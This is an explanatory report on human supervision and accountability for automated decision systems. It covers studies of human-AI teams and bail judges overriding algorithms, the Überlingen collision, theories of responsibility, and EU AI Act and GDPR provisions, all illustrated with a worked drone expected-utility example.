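The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the system's own by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

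| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Another reason a supervisor's value falls as the machine improves is that she has fewer faults to catch, even if she is just as skilled. In the drone example, suppose she catches 80% of faulty motors and needlessly recalls 10% of sound drones. If one motor in ten is faulty, she raises the average score from 40 to 76.1. If one in a hundred is faulty, she lowers it from 94 to 91.3, because in a thousand flights she would make eight useful recalls and 99 needless ones.

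These experiments don't settle whether supervision is worthwhile. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice, which is different from watching a machine act or approving an AI agent's steps. The studies also measured things like average accuracy, but a supervisor may be there to prevent one disaster, even if that means many small losses. Justifying supervision that way requires evidence that the supervisor would catch the disaster.

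### Judges who overrule a risk score

Laboratory participants have little experience and little at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

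A judge can override the algorithm just because she wants to release more people than it would, so an override doesn't by itself show skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% it scored as safest.

But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants on average. To estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers compared judges who released more of the defendants below a given risk score with judges who released fewer, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released them all.

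On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Better and weaker judges disagreed with the algorithm about equally often and about similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

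The study is strong evidence that professional experience doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the judges who overrode well and those who overrode badly had similar amounts of it. A judge with aims other than the legal one would look unskilled by this measure, though the findings were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. The researchers could estimate the share of judges who overrode well but could not reliably identify them, so a court would struggle to give only those judges the power to override.

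Public pressure doesn't seem to make supervisors better at deciding when to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

### Does a readable model help people notice its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps a supervisor know when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the apartment's details and the same predictions.

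The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it did not account for how unusual that combination is. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US average.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned only among people who saw no message warning them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers conclude that the formula probably gave people too much to look at, so they missed what was odd about the apartment.

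This seems to conflict with Sukkerd and colleagues' finding that explanations helped people notice when a robot had the wrong priorities. But their participants were looking for a flaw in the objective and could compare it with a price list. The apartment model had left something out, and the clue was in the apartment itself. By the same reasoning, the drone's table might help an operator notice a crash utility she disagrees with, but make her less likely to notice a rattle. The drone's designers could ask her what she hears before showing her the 40 and the 30.

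The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, and a mechanic might be less easily distracted. On ordinary apartments, the model made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

### A human order against a machine's advice

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft had been flying at the same altitude and talking to the same controller, who was working alone in Zurich, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. Both carried TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace.

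According to Learmount, who reported on the investigation for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within seven seconds. TCAS then told them to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his order, which may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later TCAS instruction to climb faster. Meanwhile TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they had obeyed at once, so both aircraft were descending. The Boeing's crew told Zurich about their TCAS descent at 21:35:19, 13 seconds before the collision, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which quotes the official report.

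MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a company blog, quotes the investigators' conclusion that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It adds that the Tupolev's crew might have disobeyed because the pilot's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The investigators also criticised ambiguous international rules and, above all, the controller's employer, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to give TCAS advisories precedence over a controller's instructions.

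The accident shows that a human instruction can be fatal when it replaces half of a coordinated plan. The controller could change what the Tupolev did and presumably meant well, but he gave his first order before the TCAS advisory and lacked information that the two machines had. The crew knew about both instructions but had no clear rule for choosing between them. TCAS used rules rather than expected-utility calculations, so the accident is not evidence of how well expected-utility procedures choose, but pilots who received contradictory orders from ACAS X and a controller would need the same rule.

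One accident can't show that people should always obey the machine. If a crew avoids a collision by ignoring bad advice, there is no wreckage and perhaps no investigation, so publicized cases give a distorted picture of how often overrides help.

### Can a supervisor make a bad system look safe?

Many policies allow governments to use algorithms only if a person oversees the decisions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines such policies and finds that nobody has properly tested whether people can provide the required oversight. If they can't, the requirement is worse than no safeguard, because it reassures the public and reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing anything. Sterz and colleagues summarise the proposed remedy as institutional oversight, which would require an agency to have evidence that people can supervise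 a system before relying on them to do so. They also mention that critics find it ironic that agencies often adopt an algorithm because human judgement is unreliable, then appoint a human to correct it.

There is also evidence for the usual reply that people catch what the model leaves out. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm by using information it didn't have. In the apartment experiments, people without a model priced a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms more accurately than the model did. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators spotted a system's errors.

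These findings show that overrides can help, but Green is criticising policies that assume they will. An agency that cited the best judges would still have to explain why it let the other 90% override the algorithm. Testing supervisors would answer the criticism better than citing what some of them can do. A supervisor may also improve a flawed system without making it good enough to use, and people can overlook this once a policy requires a human signature.

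### When overriding helps

A supervisor can improve on a written-out model only if she has information that isn't in the model, or if the model's probabilities or utilities are wrong. But extra information can also make decisions worse, as it did for the weaker bail judges. So an operator who hears a rattle should ask how often drones with that rattle have a bad motor.

Drone operators are better placed than judges to find out whether their overrides were right. A judge never learns whether a person she detained would have come to court, but a mechanic can inspect every recalled drone. If 30 of the last 200 recalled drones (15%) had a faulty motor, the recalls were probably worthwhile. The mechanic should also inspect the drones that finished their flights, or the operator won't learn which faults she missed. These inspection records would be a better guide to when to recall a drone than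 one memorable crash.

A supervisor needs time to form her own view before she can usefully disagree. The Uber driver had a fifth of a second after the warning. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report omitted. When a decision has to be made in seconds, it may be better to settle in advance whether the person or the machine has priority, as aviation did after Überlingen.

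A supervisor will also have more time for each case if the system refers fewer cases to her. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses. For some tasks, limiting people to the answers in the set has made the joint decisions more accurate.

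The drone could divide the work in a similar way if it had a good motor sensor. Suppose the sensor puts the fault probability at 0.01 on half the flights and 0.19 on the other half, keeping the average at 0.10. The supervisor who catches 80% of faults and needlessly recalls 10% of sound drones scores an average of 76.1 if she reviews every flight. If she reviews only the riskier half and the drone continues on the rest, the average rises to 77.4, and she has twice as long for each decision.

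A supervisor whose drone asks her only about risky flights depends on its sensor to identify them correctly. If the sensor puts the chance of a fault at 0.01 when it is really 0.20, the drone won't ask her, and she won't be listening for a rattle that could reveal the fault. She should therefore also review a random sample of the flights that the drone would have handled alone.

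## What does accountability require of a decision procedure?

Suppose the drone crashes onto a parked car during a flight that nobody reviewed. The car's owner wants to know why the drone was still in the air and who will answer for the damage. Even if an auditor had approved the drone's table and the recall button worked, neither fact would oblige anyone to explain the flight to her.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspector. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they don't have to come from the forum. Many audit offices, for example,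 can expose waste but rely on a parliament to put pressure on the people responsible.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning of accountability. A company that publishes the drone's table on its website is transparent, but it isn't accountable if no specific person or body can question it. A recall button gives a supervisor control, which for Bovens includes any means of directing conduct, while accountability mostly concerns past conduct.

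The company or the people who built and flew a drone have to be accountable for its decisions, because the drone has no duty to explain them and a fine would have no effect on it. The drone's decision procedure matters because it limits what the accountable party can explain.

### What the forum needs from the drone's makers

Before the company can justify the flight, it has to establish which numbers the drone used. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls for every automated decision to be reproducible from the stated policy and the inputs. The crashed drone's record would have to include the options, the 0.10 probability, the utilities and the software version. An investigator who runs that version with the recorded values should get expected utilities of 40 for continuing and 30 for returning. If the drone also used live weather data, the record needs the data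 from that moment, because the live data will have changed by the time of the investigation.

The company also has to lock the log before anyone knows how the flight will end. If the motor sensor had reported a 0.15 chance of a fault, continuing would have scored only 10, and the drone should have returned. If the company could edit the log after the crash, it could make the decision to continue look right just by changing 0.15 to 0.10.

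Recording the numbers doesn't justify them, so each one needs to come from someone the forum can question. For the 0.10, this could be the mechanic who counted past faults. For the −500, it should be a person or committee with the authority to decide how bad a crash is, along with a note of what they included. Where engineers set a number by tuning, as they did for ACAS X, the forum will learn more by asking who chose the tuning targets.

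The forum must then be able to challenge these reasons by its own standards. Bovens observes that public bodies often answer to several forums with different criteria, which he calls the problem of many eyes. An aviation inspector would ask whether the 0.10 matches the maintenance log, while people who live under the power line would ask whether the −500 includes any harm to them. One record can serve both, but an answer that satisfies the inspector may not address the residents' question.

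Finally, someone needs the power to change the model, because a fine does little for the people under the next flight if the drone keeps the same table. Bovens's definition doesn't strictly require this power, since it says only that the actor may face consequences, but he counts a forum's power to block or amend decisions as a possible consequence. For the drone, this could mean that a named safety officer can change the −500 to −650 for the whole fleet, and has to give the forum her reasons if she refuses.

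### Following a procedure and justifying it

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that apply the same way to every case. They say that showing that decisions meet this standard is a separate task from showing that the rules are good.

Suppose the company rates a crash at −900 over a wealthy suburb and −500 everywhere else. With a fault probability of 0.10, continuing over the suburb has an expected utility of 0, so the drone turns back there but continues over other areas. An investigator could expose a secret −900 rating by comparing the flight logs with the company's announced table of ratings. But if the company announced the −900, every flight would pass that check, even though poorer residents would still bear more of the risk.

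Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, similarly replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory results, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, cite work that traces most serious errors in automated decision systems to flawed requirements, where the program did what people asked but they had asked for the wrong thing.

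Procedural regularity is still worth proving. As Kroll and colleagues point out, people can read a published rule and still wonder whether it decided their case. The car's owner has little reason to argue about the −500 until she knows the drone used it.

A decision-maker doesn't always have to publish its rules in full to prove that it followed them. A tax authority that revealed exactly what triggers an audit would help people cheat, and Kroll and colleagues describe technical methods for showing that an authority followed its rules without disclosing them. These methods suit a forum that only wants to know whether the company followed its table of utilities, but residents who object to the utilities themselves need to see them.

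### What one crash can show

A single crash is weak evidence against the company's figure of 0.10 for the chance of a faulty motor. The car's owner may think the crash proves the figure wrong, and the company may reply that it proves nothing, since it always expected a faulty motor on one flight in ten. The company is closer to the truth, but a faulty motor is twice as likely if the true rate is 0.20 as if it is 0.10, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now think 0.20 twice as likely.

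A safe landing doesn't prove that the company was right to fly the drone. If the true fault rate is 0.20, the drone should not fly, even though four flights in five would end safely.

Kroll and colleagues describe a related problem with random decisions. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, because tails sometimes comes up. A company could likewise use its stated 10% risk to excuse every crash, unless someone counts how often crashes happen.

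Suppose an inspector reviews ten comparable flights, for each of which the drone estimated a 0.10 chance of a motor fault, and finds four faulty motors. If the estimate were right and the faults were independent, the chance of four or more would be only about 1.3%. Exactly four faults are also about eight times as likely at a true rate of 0.20 as at 0.10. The company should then have to explain the result. It might discover that all four motors came from one bad batch, in which case the estimate could be right on average and the assumption of independence wrong.

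Ten flights are often too few to reveal a bad figure, though. If the true rate were 0.20, only about 12% of sets of ten would have four or more faults. A hundred flights make a much better test, and the inspector and the company could agree that 18 or more faults will trigger an investigation. That many faults would occur about 1% of the time if the true rate were 0.10 and about 73% of the time if it were 0.20.

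They should also agree in advance on which flights count as comparable. If the company makes 1,000 flights and someone divides them into sets of ten, there is about a 72% chance that at least one set will contain four or more faults, even if the 0.10 is exactly right. Choosing a set after seeing the results could let a critic make a sound model look bad, or let the company make a bad model look sound.

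Counting faults cannot test the utility of −500 that the company gave to a crash. The company could have every probability right and still owe the car's owner a reason for choosing that number.

### Does a written utility reveal a trade-off or hide it?

The best argument for writing out a system's utilities is that people can see what they are being asked to accept. Mökander and colleagues point out that automation moves ethical deliberation from particular cases to the design of the system. A human pilot can judge each flight individually without ever saying how bad a crash would be, but a drone's designers have to specify this for all flights before the first one.

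The drone stands to gain 70 points by continuing and to lose 530 if it crashes, so it will continue as long as completing the inspection is at least 7.6 times as likely as crashing. A resident who could never check the software can still have an opinion about that ratio. Kroll and colleagues similarly expect that designing systems for accountability will make people think harder about the effects of decision rules and start discussions about policy.

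But a single number can also hide a trade-off. Suppose the −500 is made up of −100 for the wrecked drone, −150 for a power cut and −250 for possible injuries. If drones become cheaper and the −100 shrinks to −20, a crash is worth −420. The drone will then continue at fault probabilities up to about 0.135 instead of 0.117. The people below face a greater risk of injury, although nobody decided that their injuries matter less.

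The company could list the three parts separately, but it would still have to put them on one scale. Many philosophers doubt that such a scale always exists. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls values incommensurable if they have no common unit. People can often still compare such values. For example, an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas, even though justice has no unit.

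Some choices have no single best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, and it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls these cases of "reasons underdetermination", because the reasons make both options acceptable without settling which to take. In one of Kozlovski's own examples, an officer has to decide how to respond to a mutiny by soldiers who haven't been paid. A program could give a weight to deterrence, reconciliation and everything else that matters, then calculate the best punishment. Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd, because there is no best answer for more data or computing power to reveal.

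Suppose a drone must either continue its flight or return, and careful people who have heard all the arguments would defend any utility from −450 to −750 for a crash. Continuing scores 45 with a crash utility of −450 and 15 with −750, while returning scores 30 in both cases. These people's reasons rule out a utility of −5, but they don't settle whether the drone should continue. A log that shows only a score of 40 for continuing and 30 for returning leaves out this range and makes the question look settled.

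Kozlovski describes two ways to choose when reasons run out. One is to pick an acceptable interpretation arbitrarily and apply it. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is to commit to an option and thereby create a new reason for it. In both cases somebody makes a choice that the earlier reasons didn't dictate, and the forum should be able to see this. The company could record that the safety committee considered values from −450 to −750 defensible and chose −500. The committee would then have to defend −500 as its own choice and couldn't claim that the number followed from the evidence.

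Some theorists would prefer a system to make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make a system much less useful if the cases are common. The drone could pass the decision to its supervisor, but she would have no more reasons than the committee had, and far less time to decide.

The objection is a good reason not to present −500 as a measurement. But the company can't avoid the trade-off by leaving the number out, because the drone still has to continue or return, and a threshold such as the 0.05 rule would only hide the judgement from the residents. It is better to publish the number with its parts and the range it came from.

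### When nobody could have predicted the decision

A company may also claim that nobody is responsible, because nobody could have known what the machine would do. Matthias took this claim seriously in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which holds that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer normally transfers control to the operator through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.

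This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. No operator chose this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concludes that no one can justly be held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

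The gap is much smaller for a written-out model because engineers can inspect and correct its contents, as Matthias says of symbolic systems. The designer who wrote −500 knew what she was writing and could have chosen another value. If a network that learns in flight supplies the fault probability, she may not be able to predict that probability, but she can still explain how the drone weighs it against a crash.

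Even a learning system can contain choices that someone can explain. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its developers made missed cancers highly improbable but took less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and can't justly be blamed for a wrong diagnosis. Even if that is right, someone decided how many healthy people should receive a frightening diagnosis to avoid one missed cancer. That person can justify the decision to a forum, even if nobody can explain why the program misread a particular sample.

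### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

Sometimes people control every part of a decision, but outsiders can't work out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and says an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s, because many people contribute to a program and few see the whole. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it.

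| Whom the forum holds to account | In the drone's case |
|---|---|
| The organisation as a whole | The company pays for the car |
| The person at the top | The chief executive answers in public, then questions her own staff |
| Any member of the organisation | The trainee who charges the batteries could have to answer for the −500 |
| Each person for their own contribution | The mechanic answers for the 0.10 and the safety officer for the −500 |

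Holding the company to account is the quickest way to compensate the car's owner. Bovens thinks holding individuals to account is the most morally adequate approach, because it matches blame to what each person did. This approach also most needs a record of who supplied each number. If the true fault rate was 0.20, the forum should start with the mechanic, who may have counted carelessly or had too few flights to count. The safety officer's −500 might have been reasonable. Such a record also eases the trade-off Chiodo and colleagues described between involving people and knowing who did what.

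Without a record of the decision, people may blame the human operator closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers.

Kozlovski discusses a case that shows why holding the operator accountable can be a poor choice. A hiring executive rejects a Black woman's application because an accredited program advised it. He has good reason to think the program is fair, but it is biased. He can explain why he trusted the program, but not why it advised rejecting her. Blaming him would be unfair, and questioning him wouldn't reveal the real reason for the rejection.

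The drone's operator is in much the same position if her screen shows only that a fault is unlikely and prompts her to confirm the flight. Adding a confirmation button doesn't transfer the designer's responsibility for the −500 to the operator. The designer could share that responsibility by showing the operator the number and giving her the time and authority to reject it.

### Meaningful human control

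In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". As Kozlovski explains, the first is tracking, which requires a system, including the people and institutions around the machine, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second is tracing, which requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. That person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

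Tracking constrains the utilities. If the designer assigns every crash a utility of −500, the drone will fly on over a full playground just as it would over an empty field. An auditor can check this by changing only what is below the drone in a simulation and seeing whether the decision changes. Tracing would fail if the designer had left the company and nobody still there knew what the −500 included, however carefully she had chosen it.

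Kozlovski mainly argues that tracking is incomplete because it requires the system to act on the balance of reasons even when the reasons don't settle the choice.

In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) doubts that meaningful human control is enough, because people in different fields mean different things by "control" and nobody can change the outcome once an autonomous weapon has been launched. Verdiesen proposes focusing instead on human oversight, which includes the institutions that govern a system. Nobody can recall the inspection drone once it is beyond radio range either, but a forum can still question the people who sent it.

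### Responsibility for the decision to delegate

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that someone is still responsible for harm after a loss of control. When people delegate a task, they choose to give up control over how the delegate does it, so they can't use the lack of control as an excuse. Porter argues that the harm is as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, even if they could not have foreseen it.

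Several people take part in the decision to delegate. The user starts the task, regulators approve the system for it, and developers "bind" the system by setting its goals and limits. A designer who sets the drone's utilities binds it in this sense, so on Porter's account the crash is attributable to her as well as to the operator who launched the drone and the regulators who allowed such flights.

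This means only that other people may fairly judge her for the crash. Porter uses a separate test for whether she deserves blame. To avoid blame, she must have taken reasonable care, her assessment of the risk must have included moral considerations such as who bears it and whether they can refuse, and the purpose of the flight must justify the risk. She could fail this test even if the 0.10 was accurate and the drone maximised expected utility correctly.

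Porter draws here on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that judging an action requires considering who exposes whom to a risk, and with what intentions, as well as the values and probabilities of the outcomes. Designers could partly address this by giving a crash a lower utility when it would hurt a stranger than when it would hurt the drone's owner. Intentions are harder to include, because two companies could use identical tables, one to keep a hospital's electricity on and the other to film an advertisement.

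Porter's test is very strict because it requires a justifying purpose. In one example, a woman lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket, and it injures a child whom its sensors detected too late. She was not clearly negligent, but Porter regards shopping as a morally neutral purpose, which doesn't justify the risk. Yet people impose small risks on each other for neutral purposes every day, and few would blame a careful human driver for going shopping. Porter answers that delegation exposes people to a different kind of harm, caused by a machine that may act in ways no human would and that nobody may be able to stop. That is a reason for extra care, but it is less clear that it makes every such trip blameworthy.

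The argument about attribution doesn't depend on such a strict test, and it also covers systems with learned objectives. If the drone had learned to fly from experience, no one would have written −500, but someone would still have chosen the training rewards and someone would have approved the flights. They could tell the car's owner what they rewarded, which fault rates they tested, and why they thought that was enough to let the drone fly over her street, even though they couldn't tell her what utility it gives to a crash.

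## What does the law require of automated decisions and their supervisors?

The company that flew the drone may owe the car's owner an explanation even if the law doesn't require one. Its legal duty depends on where the drone flies, what kind of decision it makes and whether it uses personal data. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 covers the design and use of AI systems, and its older data protection law, the GDPR, covers automated decisions about individuals.

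### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing, as well as AI safety components in certain products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a supervisor must be able to:

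- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A drone's stop button would have to make the drone land or return, because switching off its motors in mid-air would not be a safe halt.

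These are mostly things the supervisor must be able to do, and the article sets no standard for how well she must do them. Its rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, border control and asylum where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

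Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and how people can oversee it. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps deployers interpret the output. For the drone, the provider might state that the 0.10 came from older motors and is less reliable in hot weather.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the times of each use and the names of the people who checked the result. Other systems must be able to record "relevant" events, but the article doesn't specify whether these include the probabilities and utilities behind a decision.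 An auditor couldn't rerun the drone's calculation from a log entry that contained only "continued at 14:02".

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of every input, output and error is not enough when people and machines work together, because failures often come from confusion over who should check what. The drone's log could record that an operator confirmed the flight but not whether she saw the scores of 40 and 30.

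Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't extend to systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

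### When these rules start to apply

Articles 12 to 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

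Article 86 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Many older systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If at least one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the company can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements. If changing the value assigned to a crash from −500 to −650 counted as a significant design change, a company would have a reason to keep the −500.

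### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene.

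A company might try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells it to banks. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

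The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The German court had warned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. It is much less clear whether the score would count as a decision if a bank followed it in 70% of cases.

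The judgment makes the agency responsible for the probability, but the applicant may also need to know the bank's utilities. Suppose a bank gains 10 if a customer repays and loses 90 if she doesn't. It should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 0.90, since 0.90 × 10 = 0.10 × 90. A bank that loses only 60 should lend at anything above about 0.86. An applicant with a score of 0.88 would get a loan from the second bank but not the first, and SCHUFA could fully explain her score without being able to tell her why the first bank refused. Article 86 of the AI Act may help her, because it requires an explanation from whoever used the score.

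Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act is more permissive than Article 22 because it generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it. It keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records.

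Someone who confirms every score without reading it would presumably fail the British test. It is harder to judge a loan officer who reads each file for two minutes and agrees with the score 98% of the time. She may be checking carefully and finding the score very accurate, or she may be deferring to it. The Act doesn't specify how to tell the difference, although it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

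### Why a formula is not an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) case, a phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good.

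An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the firm should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also thought the firm should list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used the same formula for everyone.

The Court of Justice took a different approach. It held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

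The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is persuasive but false. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the good score it showed the customer and the bad one it used. But a short explanation is harder to check than a formula. The Court's ruling on trade secrets may help, because a company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

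These rights could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The drone's record under both tests

Neither test would apply directly to the drone. Article 22 doesn't cover it because its table contains no personal data. According to the Omnibus, AI systems under certain product laws, including the aviation law, are "for most purposes" not directly subject to the AI Act. Those laws will incorporate similar requirements later.

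A table of written-out utilities could still count as AI, since the Omnibus's list of technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation". This raises the question of how well the drone's record would meet both tests if they applied.

| Part of the record | Article 14 | *Dun & Bradstreet* |
|---|---|---|
| Full table, with scores of 40 and 30 | Helps a trained supervisor interpret the choice | Too little for a layperson by itself |
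| The drone turns back if the fault probability is above 0.117 | Helps her judge whether to override | Close to what the Court suggested |
| Where the 0.10 came from, and when it is unreliable | Helps her understand the system's limits | Supports the explanation |
| Why the committee chose −500 | Useful, but the article doesn't clearly require it | Arguably one of the "principles" applied |
| Locked log of the values used | Helps to detect malfunctions | Shows what the drone actually applied |

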